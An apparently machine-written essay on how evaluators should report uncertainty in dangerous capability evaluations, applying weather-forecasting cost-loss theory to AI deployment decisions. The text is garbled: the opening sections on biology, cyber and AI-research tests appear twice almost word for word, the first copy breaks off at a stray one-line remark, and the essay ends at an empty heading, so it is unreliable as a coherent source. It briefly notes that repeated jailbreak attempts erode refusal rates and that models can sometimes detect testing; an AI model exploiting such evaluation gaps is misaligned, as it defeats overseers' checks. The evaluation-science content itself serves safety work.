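# Reporting uncertainty in dangerous capability evaluations to the people who decide on deployment

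## What these evaluations measure and who uses the results

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Common subjects are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, which worries evaluators because AI progress could then outpace human checks. The companies that build the models run many of these tests. Outside organisations and government institutes run others, often in the last weeks before a release. The results go to a decider, the person or body in a company or government that chooses whether and how to deploy a model.

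Many companies commit in advance to how they will respond to a worrying result. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company's policy or a rule requires stronger safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated policies for managing such risks in 2025. A score near a threshold can delay a product or change who may use it, so an error in that score matters more than an error in an ordinary benchmark score.

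### Biology, cyberattack and AI research

Tests in biology range from written questions to laboratory trials with people. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes recent written tests. SecureBio, which assesses AI models for biological misuse, had access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra for about three weeks before its public release in November 2026. The model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a collection of hard questions about virology and laboratory work, compared with a human expert baseline of 21.6%. SecureBio excluded refused questions from the calculation, so the score reflects what the model can answer, and a customer facing the full safeguards would get fewer correct answers.

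A high score on written questions does not show that a novice with the answers could grow a virus. Uplift studies test this more directly by measuring how much better people do at a task with an AI model than without it. One group works with the model, another has only the internet, and researchers compare their results. Laws and treaties restrict real weapons work, so researchers often substitute a similar but harmless task, such as culturing low-risk bacteria.

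Cyber evaluators can test models on real software. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the same line, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two flaws that the software's maintainers hadn't known about. Experts also tested it against a hardened browser and operating system, and it broke into both.

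Assessments of AI research automation rely on several kinds of evidence rather than a single test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the document in which the developer describes its testing of the model, draws on internal measures of how much the model speeds up Anthropic's own research, a list of the model's shortcomings compared with human researchers, and outside tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic concluded that the model remained well below its human researchers and engineers, that any acceleration was in line with current trends, and that the risk was low. This conclusion is a judgement based on all of that evidence, and Anthropic gives no error bar for it.

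### The decisions that hang on a result

One option between releasing a model freely and never releasing it is to release it with safeguards, as Anthropic did in September 2026. The company judged, "with some uncertainty", that its model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It then sold the same model in two forms: Fable 5.1 for everyone, with filters on dangerous biology and cyber requests, and Mythos 5.1 for vetted users, with fewer restrictions.

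OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached its Critical threshold. A model meets that threshold if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. Because of this possibility, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and said it would bring in government agencies and safety organisations as testers. On 1 September, 25 days after the announcement, it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. Two days later, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it released the model with stronger protections. At first, only a small group of testers had access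 to its advanced cyber functions.

A developer can delay a release for reasons other than a capability score. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep pace with development. Johnson (2026) adds in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company might extend a six-week delay to its next model if it was not satisfied with progress by January, and that it urged federal pauses in AI training.

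Governments can test a model, demand evidence from its developer, set conditions on its release or try to block it. Bengio and colleagues found that both companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on evaluations.

Developers also use the results to adjust safeguards, and GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists this use alongside the release decision. For example, SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the external biology filters switched off, and it refused only 2.1% of requests to help evade DNA suppliers' screening of orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all such requests. This fix did not require a prior estimate of the model's overall danger.

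### From a test score to a capability

For most of these decisions, evaluators first estimate what the model can do from its score. Someone then has to judge how likely serious harm is, given that ability, and choose an action. Each step adds uncertainty, and the usual statistics cover only part of the uncertainty in the first step.

Take a model that succeeds in 60 of 100 independent trials. The point estimate, a single number given as the best guess, is 60%. A second run of 100 trials would probably give a slightly different number, and the standard error measures the size of that scatter:

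√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points.

Going 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 70%. If evaluators repeated the study many times and built an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would cover the true success rate. People often misread this as a 95% probability that the true rate lies between 50% and 70%.

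A credible interval does support that claim, but the analyst must first choose a statistical model and prior assumptions. If the analyst treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely beforehand, the 95% credible interval is about 50% to 69%, almost the same range. If the analyst also gives full weight to 100 earlier trials in which a similar model succeeded 40 times, the interval moves to about 43% to 57%. Each range is right given its assumptions, so a decider can't judge the range without seeing them.

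The interval depends on the trials being independent. Suppose the 100 trials were really 20 tasks with five attempts each, and the model either always or never solved a given task. The evaluators would then have only 20 pieces of information about how it handles tasks of this sort, and the interval would widen to roughly 39% to 81%. Repeated attempts reduce the noise between runs but add no new tasks. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) shows the same problem with a harmless skill, operating phone apps. It tested three leading models on 387 scenarios, with 20 attempts for each configuration sampled. Even with thousands of attempts, the intervals for single apps stayed wide, because differences between apps accounted for most of the uncertainty. The simple formula understated that uncertainty and made fragile differences between models look statistically significant.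 Dangerous capability evaluations often have far fewer tasks, such as OpenAI's set of 20 browser flaws, and uplift studies are limited in the same way by their number of participants.

More trials would narrow all of these intervals but would not correct for weak elicitation, the failure to draw out a model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe an older case in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the flaws of one type in a cyber benchmark. Another team gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. A tight confidence interval around the 5% would still have understated the model's ability. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations set a lower bound on ability, because a model that fails a task may still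 be able to do it with better elicitation.

I would put less weight on that asymmetry where contamination is possible.

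## What these evaluations measure and who uses the results

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Common subjects are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Automated research worries evaluators because it could make AI progress too fast for human checks to keep up. The companies that build the models run many of these tests. Outside organisations and government institutes run others, often in the last weeks before a release. The results go to a decider, the person or body in a company or government that chooses whether and how to deploy a model.

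Many companies commit in advance to how they will respond to a worrying result. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which company policy or a rule requires stronger safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated policies for managing such risks in 2025. A score near a threshold can delay a product or change who may use it, so an error in that score can have more serious consequences than an error in an ordinary benchmark.

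### Biology, cyberattack and AI research

Tests in biology range from written questions to laboratory trials with people. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes a recent set that included written questions. SecureBio, which assesses AI models for biological misuse, had access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra for about three weeks before its public release in November 2026. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a collection of hard questions about virology and laboratory work, the model scored about 61%, compared with a human expert baseline of 21.6%. SecureBio excluded refused questions, so the 61% measures what the model can answer, and a customer facing the full safeguards could get fewer correct answers.

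A model's high score on written questions does not show that a novice with its answers could grow a virus. Researchers test this more directly with uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with an AI model than without it (the "uplift"). One group works with the model, another has only the internet, and the researchers compare their results. Laws and treaties restrict real weapons work, so researchers often use a similar but harmless task, such as culturing low-risk bacteria.

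Cyber evaluators can test models on real software. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the same line, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it got through the defences of both.

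Assessments of AI research automation rely on several kinds of evidence rather than a single test. A system card is the document in which a developer describes its testing of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 draws on internal measures of how much the model speeds up Anthropic's own research, a list of the model's shortcomings compared with human researchers, and outside tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic concluded that the model remained well below its human researchers and engineers, that any acceleration was in line with current trends, and that the risk was low. These conclusions are judgements, and there is no formula for combining the evidence into a number with an error bar.

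### The decisions that hang on a result

Those who decide on deployment have several options between releasing a model freely and never releasing it. One is to release it with safeguards, as Anthropic did in September 2026. The company judged that its model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It held this view "with some uncertainty". It then released the same model to everyone as Fable 5.1, with filters on dangerous biology and cyber requests, and to vetted users as Mythos 5.1, with fewer restrictions.

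OpenAI paused some work on Astra before it was sure that the model had reached its Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the threshold. A model meets it if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. On that basis, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and said it would work with government agencies and safety organisations to test the model. On 1 September it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, and announced that only a small group of testers would have its advanced cyber functions at first. Two days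 later, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it released the model with stronger protections.

A company can delay a model's release for reasons other than a capability score. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep pace with development. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), the company might extend the six-week delay if its progress by January fell short, and it urged federal pauses in AI training.

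Governments can test a model, demand evidence from its developer, set conditions on its release or try to block it. Bengio and colleagues found that both companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on evaluations.

Results also shape safeguards, a use that GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists alongside the release decision. For example, SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the external biology filters switched off and found that it refused only 2.1% of requests to help evade the screening of DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. This fix did not require an estimate of the overall danger.

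### From a test score to a capability

Most of these decisions depend on several steps of inference. Evaluators use a model's score to estimate what it can do. Someone then has to judge how probable serious harm is, given that ability, and choose an action. Every step adds uncertainty, and the usual statistics measure only part of the uncertainty in the first step.

Take a model that succeeds in 60 of 100 independent trials. The point estimate, the single number that serves as the best guess, is 60%. A second run of 100 trials would probably give a slightly different number, and the standard error measures the size of that scatter:

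√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points.

Going 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 70%. The 95% means that if evaluators repeated the study many times and built an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true success rate. People often misread it as a 95% probability that the true rate lies between 50% and 70%.

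A credible interval does support that claim, but the analyst must first choose a statistical model and prior assumptions. If the analyst treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely beforehand, the 95% credible interval is about 50% to 69%, almost the same range. If the analyst also gives full weight to 100 earlier trials in which a similar model succeeded 40 times, the interval moves to about 43% to 57%. Each range is correct given its assumptions, so a decider cannot judge a range without knowing them.

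The interval assumes that the 100 trials are independent. If they were instead 20 tasks with five attempts each, and the model either always or never solved a given task, the evaluators would have only 20 independent results, and the interval would widen to roughly 39% to 81%. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) demonstrates the problem on a harmless skill, operating phone apps. The experiment covered three leading models and 387 scenarios, with 20 attempts for each configuration in the sample. Even with thousands of attempts, the intervals for single apps stayed wide because differences between apps accounted for most of the uncertainty. The simple formula understated that uncertainty and made fragile differences between models look statistically significant. A dangerous capability evaluation may have far fewer tasks, as OpenAI's set of 20 browser flaws shows,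 and a small uplift study has the same problem because it has few participants.

More tasks would narrow these intervals but would not correct for weak elicitation, the failure to draw out a model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe an old but still instructive case. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the flaws of one type in a cyber benchmark. When another team gave the same model better tools and a better working procedure, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. A tight confidence interval around the 5% would have been precise but far below what the model could do. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations set a lower bound on ability, because a success proves that the model can do the task but a failure may only reflect weak elicitation. Even a success proves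 little if the model had seen the answer in training.

### From a capability to harm, and to an action

A model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that attackers do not draw their tasks from it. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference with more than 100 participants, uses the term external validity for how well a test result carries over to real conditions, and finds that it is often weak in existing benchmarks and audits. Anthropic had this problem when it tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run campaigns of harmful manipulation. A version without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds. But the targets were simulated people, and the test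 appeared too easy to separate strong models from stronger ones, so Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive.

The behaviour of attackers is even harder to predict. Evaluators who want to show that a model adds no risk of misuse must be better than any attacker at finding dangerous uses for it. They are probably better than amateurs, but they may not be better than a state with its own specialists, and much of what such a state can do is secret. To compare this uncertainty with the error bar on a score, take some invented numbers. Suppose that between 2 and 20 groups a year would attempt an attack, and that access to the model raises each group's chance of success by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The expected number of extra successful attacks is then between 0.002 and 0.2 a year, a hundredfold range. Doubling the test from 100 to 200 trials would narrow the interval on the score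 from 50–70% to about 53–67%, but would hardly narrow the range of expected attacks.

The choice of action also depends on the safeguards and the stakes. OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time, unless another safeguard blocked them. Whoever decides on deployment also has to weigh a precaution's drawbacks, including those for people who would have used the model to defend their systems. The cost-loss ratio divides these drawbacks by the loss the precaution would prevent. The precaution is worth taking if the probability of harm is higher than that ratio.

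A confidence interval covers the variation between trials, but not uncertainty about the scoring rules, the choice of tasks or the link between test results and real harm. OpenAI reported 95% confidence intervals for some of its jailbreak results for Astra. In the same document, it warned that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, partly because the model can sometimes detect that it is being tested. None of the document's intervals include this uncertainty about reliability.

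### How far the tests reach

A system's performance before deployment does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be afterwards, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". One reason is that many benchmarks do not measure the skill they are meant to measure, and a model can often use a shortcut to answer a multiple-choice question correctly. Real use also adds conditions that tests lack, and no one can foresee every way a widely used system will fail.

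The gap between test scores and real-world danger could run in either direction. A cyber benchmark overstates a model's ability if its questions leaked into the training data, but understates the danger if the model failed at a step that a human partner could easily have handled. In biology, Bengio and colleagues report that one recent uplift study found substantial help from models without safeguards, while earlier studies found little or none, generally without statistical significance. Those studies were small, their participants may not have resembled real attackers, and newer models soon made the results out of date. The report's evidence ends in December 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, but higher scores on the same kinds of test do not narrow the gap.

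So the tests can support a claim that a model performed certain tasks under certain conditions, and sometimes a claim that it helped people do them. They give much weaker support to any estimate of the probability of a catastrophe, and Song and colleagues judged that the tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability. The people deciding on deployment must still decide, and they rely on whatever description of the evidence reaches them. An evaluator who saw 60 successes in 100 trials could report "60%" or "60%, with a 95% interval of 50% to 70%". The evaluator could also add that better tools might raise the score and that nobody has tested the step from these tasks to a real attack. These reports all describe the same trials. Which one leads to the best decision?

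## The cost-loss rule and when error bars change the best action

Reporting "60%, with a 95% interval of 50% to 70%" instead of "60%" matters only if the interval would change someone's decision. Meteorologists have studied this kind of question for about a century, because a frost warning doesn't help a fruit grower who would have lit the heaters anyway. Their simplest model has two possible actions and two possible outcomes.

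### Deriving the rule

Suppose that a precaution costs C and would completely prevent a loss L. For a model release, the precaution might be a delay or a filter, and C would include the sales and the useful work that people lose because of it. The decider's expense is then:

| | Harm would otherwise occur | Harm would not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution | C | C |
| Go without it | L | 0 |

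The precaution costs C whatever happens. Going without it costs L with probability p and nothing otherwise, which averages out at pL. The precaution is the cheaper choice when C is less than pL, so the decider should act when

p > C/L.

If a precaution costs $20 million and the loss it would prevent is $1 billion, the cost-loss ratio is 2%. A 3% chance of harm then justifies the precaution, even though the harm probably wouldn't happen without it.

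Few safeguards prevent the whole loss. If one prevents only a fraction e of it, a decider who takes the precaution pays C and still faces an expected loss of p(1 − e)L. Comparing that total with pL gives

p > C/(eL).

Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* reaches the same result from a table with a different expense in every cell. The ratio becomes the cost of acting divided by the part of the loss that acting can prevent.

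It is easy to overestimate e by ignoring repeated attempts. If every attacker tried only once, Astra's 91.5% refusal rate would raise the threshold in the $20 million example only slightly, from 2% to 2.2%. If each attacker made ten independent attempts and faced no other obstacle, e would fall to 41% and the threshold would rise to 4.9%. The probability of harm must be higher to justify the cost of a weak safeguard, which can be a reason to pay for a stronger one.

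The cost-loss model is older than computer forecasting. Wilks, in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, credits its standard form to Thompson in 1950 and finds a similar structure in two 1922 papers by Ångström and Bilham. Allan Murphy, a pioneer of checking forecasts against outcomes, used the model in 1977 to measure what a forecast is worth. Few people used that measure until Richardson and Wilks rediscovered it around 2000.

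Most of the cost-loss ratios researchers have calculated for real weather decisions are low. Richardson lists 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. A road authority with a ratio of 0.125 should send out its lorries at a 13% chance of ice.

### What a forecast is worth

A forecaster can be accurate and still be of little use. CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, gives the example of predicting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. Relative value measures usefulness instead, by comparing what a decider spends with the forecast, without it and with a perfect one:

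V = (E_base − E_forecast) / (E_base − E_perfect).

E_base is the average expense of a decider who knows only the base rate o, the share of occasions on which the event happens. Such a decider can either always act or never act, so E_base is the smaller of C and oL. With a perfect forecast, the decider would incur C only when the event was coming, so E_perfect = oC. The value of a forecast ranges from 0 if it saves nothing to 1 if it is perfect.

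The expense of following a yes-or-no forecast depends on the hit rate H, the share of events that the forecaster warned about, and on the false alarm rate F, the share of non-events that also got a warning. The decider pays C after every warning and L after every miss:

E_forecast = C[Ho + F(1 − o)] + L(1 − H)o.

Putting these expressions into the definition, and writing α for C/L, gives Richardson's formula:

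V = [min(α, o) − Fα(1 − o) + Ho(1 − α) − o] / [min(α, o) − oα].

CAWCR has an invented year of rain forecasts that shows how this works. Rain fell on 105 of 365 days. The forecaster predicted 82 of them, missed 23 and raised 38 false alarms, so o is 0.29, H is 0.78 and F is 0.15. Take a decider whose precaution costs a fifth of the loss. Without forecasts, the best plan is to protect every day, which costs 365 × 0.2 = 73 times L over the year. Following the forecasts means paying for 120 warnings and 23 misses, or 120 × 0.2 + 23 = 47 times L. Perfect forecasts would bring the bill down to 105 × 0.2 = 21 times L. The relative value is therefore

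(73 − 47) / (73 − 21) = 0.5.

For a decider with a ratio of 5%, the same forecasts have a value of −0.83. Protecting every day would cost this decider about 18 times L, while following the forecasts would cost 29 times L because 23 wet days would go unprotected.

It rained on 9.4% of the days with a dry forecast and 68% of the days with a wet one. The forecasts help only people whose cost-loss ratios lie between those two figures. Anyone with a lower ratio should take precautions even after a dry forecast, and anyone with a higher ratio should go without them even after a wet one. Similarly, an evaluator's finding that a model is below a danger threshold justifies dropping a precaution only if the remaining chance of harm is lower than the decision-maker's ratio.

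### Doubt about the probability alone changes nothing

Suppose that half of a panel of experts puts the probability of harm at 1%, the other half puts it at 19%, and the decider finds the two views equally believable. The expected loss without the precaution is

0.5 × 0.01L + 0.5 × 0.19L = 0.10L.

A firm probability of 10% would give the same figure. In both cases, a decision-maker should act if their cost-loss ratio is 5% but not if it is 15%. The spread doesn't affect the decision because the expected loss is proportional to p, and so depends only on the average of p.

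Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, uses the failure of nuclear power plants to argue that someone who is unsure of the probability of a single event, and has no further information, should logically use the mean of the candidate values. *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* uses this point to criticize official guidance on risks ranging from terrorism to health. The guidance urges analysts to quantify their doubts about probabilities, but the paper argues that doing so often has no value for the decision.

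The result holds for a single choice with no chance to learn more, and only if the reported number is the mean, which a best guess often isn't. The invented example in the previous section gave a range of 0.002 to 0.2 extra successful attacks a year. Someone asked for a best guess might well name 0.02, which is ten times the bottom and a tenth of the top. If the range is a 95% credible interval and the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the mean is about 0.04, because the high values pull it up. A precaution that costs 3% of the loss from one attack looks too expensive at 0.02 but is worthwhile at 0.04. A decider who sees only the best guess will wrongly reject it, but one who also sees the range can work out the mean.

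Error bars can also matter when a risk is repeated. Over ten independent occasions, a risk known to be 10% each time gives a 65% chance of at least one harmful event. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% on all ten occasions or 19% on all ten, that chance falls to 49%, but several events become more likely. The expected number of events is one in both cases, so the best action is the same as long as the losses add up. It may differ if the first event would do most of the damage.

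### Spread matters when harm begins above a capability level

Evaluators usually measure a capability rather than the probability of harm, and the danger may rise sharply once the capability reaches a certain level. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) gives the example of a decision-maker who fears that a model would let software developers without security expertise attack critical infrastructure. It recommends starting from the deployment decision, then identifying the threat, the capabilities it requires and the level at which they become dangerous.

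Suppose that the danger line on such a scale is 50 and that harm is certain above it and impossible below it. If the uncertainty about a model's true capability follows a bell curve, the chance that the model is over the line is:

| Standard deviation | Estimate of 40 | Estimate of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 3.5 million | almost 100% |
| 5 | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| 10 | 16% | 84% |
| 20 | 31% | 69% |

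With an estimate of 40, a decider whose ratio is 5% should release the model if the standard deviation is 2 and take the precaution if it is 10. The best action changes at a standard deviation of about 6, so a report that gives only the estimate leaves out information the decider needs. The next section describes a real case of an estimate below a danger line, the Red River flood of 1997.

This is consistent with the result for the 1%-or-19% panel, where the average probability was 10% however far apart the experts were. In this case, a wider curve raises the average probability because it puts more of the possible values above the line.

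With an estimate of 60, a wider spread lowers the chance of being over the line, so a decider whose ratio is 90% should act if the standard deviation is 2 but not if it is 10. A ratio this high can arise even for a catastrophe, and even when the precaution costs far less than 90% of the loss. If a model over the line has only a 10% chance of causing the loss, a precaution that costs 9% of the loss is worth taking only when the chance of being over the line is at least 90%. The chance stays below 50% for the estimate of 40 and above 50% for the estimate of 60, however wide the curve. More spread therefore favours the precaution when a small chance of being over the line is enough to justify it, and can favour going without it when a large chance is needed.

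The standard deviation has to include all the uncertainty about the capability. If scatter between trials gives a 95% interval of 36 to 44, the standard deviation from scatter is about 2. Suppose that weak elicitation and a poor choice of tasks add independent uncertainty with a standard deviation of 9.8. The total is then √(2² + 9.8²) ≈ 10, and the chance of being over the line rises from 1 in 3.5 million to 16%. An evaluator who reported only the scatter between trials would give the interval as 36 to 44 in both cases. If the uncertainty is mainly about elicitation, the estimate of 40 is probably also too low.

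Developers make some allowance for this with safety buffers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes setting a warning level short of the dangerous capability, by a margin measured in months or computing power. One reason is that developers can't run evaluations constantly. The cost-loss rule suggests how large the buffer should be. For a ratio of 5%, the warning level should be 1.64 standard deviations below the danger line. That puts the warning level at 47 if the standard deviation is 2, and at 34 if it is 10. For a ratio of 1% and a standard deviation of 10, the warning level should be 27.

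### Spread gives further testing its value

The value of information is the expected gain from learning more before deciding. Return to the panel that is split between 1% and 19%, and take a decider with a ratio of 5%. Without more evidence, the decider acts and pays 0.05L. Now suppose that a perfect test could establish which half of the panel is right. If the answer is 1%, the decider goes without the precaution and faces an expected loss of 0.01L. If it is 19%, the decider acts and pays 0.05L. The average is

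0.5 × 0.01L + 0.5 × 0.05L = 0.03L.

The test saves 0.02L, or $20 million if the loss L is $1 billion. It is worth running if it costs less than that, including the cost of any delay.

If the panel had been split between 9% and 11%, the mean would still be 10% and the decider would still act, but the perfect test would be worth nothing because the decider would act whatever the result. The wider spread in the 1%-or-19% case therefore doesn't change what to do today, but it determines whether to keep testing. The value of the test in that case also depends on the cost-loss ratio. It is zero if the ratio is below 1% or above 19%, and it is highest, at 0.045L, when the ratio is 10%, where acting and not acting have the same expected cost without the test.

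Real tests make mistakes, and a test's value falls quickly as its accuracy drops. Suppose the test is right 80% of the time, whichever half of the panel is right. After a reassuring result, the probability of harm is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 19% = 4.6%, only just below the 5% ratio, and the saving shrinks from 0.02L to 0.002L. At 75% accuracy, the probability after a reassuring result is 5.5%, so the decider should take the precaution whatever the result, and the test has no value.

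Evaluators can do some of this arithmetic before testing. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives a formula for how much a clean result would establish at a given harm rate and sample size. At a harm rate of 1% and with 520 prompts, for example, finding no harmful answers counts for 1.4 times as much as finding one. A model that did harm on 1% of independent prompts would have about a 0.5% chance of giving no harmful answers to 520 of them, so a clean result is strong evidence against a rate that high. But a model that did harm on 0.1% of prompts would pass the same test 59% of the time, and in a product with millions of users, that rate could still mean a great many harmful answers.

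A finding also has no value if nobody can act on it. In discussing a company that used AI agents, *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) argues that evaluation is valuable only through the repairs that depend on it. The company received findings every fortnight but changed its production system only three times in five months. It may have had a policy of bundling changes together, but if repair was the bottleneck, more frequent testing would have added little.

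### A yes-or-no verdict fixes one ratio for everyone

A forecaster who issues only "bad weather" or "no bad weather" must choose a probability at which to issue the warning. Wilks shows how this affects users, using an invented set of reliable forecasts and a base rate of 30%. The table gives the average expense for two deciders, calculated from those forecasts and expressed relative to each decider's own loss L.

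| What the decider receives | Ratio of 5% | Ratio of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The base rate only | 0.050L | 0.300L |
| A warning when the probability reaches 30% | 0.059L | 0.261L |
| A warning when the probability reaches 50% | 0.103L | 0.238L |
| The probability itself | 0.036L | 0.238L |

Warnings issued at a probability of 50% suit a decider whose cost-loss ratio is 50%. A decider with a ratio of 5% would do better to ignore the warnings and protect every time, which costs less than half as much as following them. Both can use the probabilities themselves. In Wilks's view, a forecaster who withholds the probabilities is in effect making the decision without knowing anyone's costs.

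Forecasts of real weather follow the same pattern. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, compared a single high-resolution forecast of summer rain in Europe with an ensemble, a set of forecasts run from slightly different starting points to give a probability. The ensemble was worth more at every cost-loss ratio, and the single forecast was worth nothing to users with high or low ratios. Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, converted an AI system from single forecasts to ensembles. One day ahead, the single forecast had value for ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, and the ensemble for ratios between 0.01 and 0.89.

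Part of that gain came from better forecasting, since the new ensemble's average was also 8% more accurate one day ahead. Palmer and Richardson offer a cleaner comparison because the underlying forecast stayed the same. Attaching a distribution of past errors to the single high-resolution forecast made it more valuable, although the ensemble was still better in the medium range.

People who decide on AI deployment differ in their cost-loss ratios at least as much as users of weather forecasts do. Suppose a delay would cost a company $20 million and prevent $1 billion of damage, of which the company would bear $100 million. The company's ratio is 20%, while a government that counts the whole loss has a ratio of 2%. If the probability of the damage is between 2% and 20%, the government should favor the delay and the company should oppose it, even if they agree on all the evidence. If the evaluator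 reports only that the model is "acceptable", readers can't tell whose ratio the verdict reflects.

A capability threshold also includes a judgement about costs and losses, and an outsider who weighs them differently cannot separate that judgement from the evidence. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) found that companies used a model's capabilities to define what was too dangerous to release, and did not seem to set limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept.

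### Acting now or waiting for a better test

Decision-makers can often wait for more information. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (Jewson, Scher and Messori, 2020) extends the cost-loss model to cover this option. In its example, an organiser has planned an event for Saturday. Cancelling on Thursday costs C₂, cancelling on Friday costs more, C₁, and bad weather at the event costs L, which is larger still. Friday's forecast will be better than Thursday's.

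On Friday the ordinary rule applies, and the organiser cancels if the probability of bad weather is above C₁/L. On Thursday the organiser needs two other quantities. One is p′, the chance that Friday's forecast will lead to a cancellation. The other is p̂, the chance of bad weather if Friday's forecast is good enough to go ahead. Waiting then has an expected expense of

p′C₁ + (1 − p′)p̂L,

and the organiser should cancel on Thursday if C₂ is lower than this.

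The formula also applies to the split panel. Acting now costs 0.05L, and a perfect test will be ready later. Because the panel is evenly split, p′ is 0.5 and p̂ is 1%. If the precaution will still cost 0.05L after the test, waiting costs 0.03L on average and is the better choice. If the later precaution would cost more than 0.09L, acting now is better.

Jewson and colleagues tried the method on 2,500 simulated cases with L = 1, C₁ = 0.1 and C₂ = 0.05. It did better than always waiting, always deciding on Thursday, or applying the ordinary rule on each day in turn. When cancelling on Friday was much more expensive, some of the simpler strategies did just as well. A first trial on 20 years of summer temperature forecasts for Stockholm was inconclusive, possibly because the one-day and two-day forecasts were almost equally good. Messori, Jewson and Scher later reported better decisions in most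 settings with real temperature forecasts in *Decide now or wait for the next forecast?* (2021). In a 2022 presentation with the same title, they argued that forecasters should consider publishing how much their forecasts tend to change. An AI evaluator could likewise report how much another month of testing might change the result.

In the weather example, waiting from Thursday to Friday does no harm, but a model that is already in use could do harm while the evaluators work. If the risk in the split-panel case is spread evenly over time, the harm expected during the test outweighs the benefit of waiting once the test takes up more than about a fifth of the period at risk. A temporary pause avoids much of this harm. When OpenAI stopped some of its work on Astra in August 2026 and continued testing, it limited the risk without committing itself to a permanent restriction.

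### Probabilities that nobody can check

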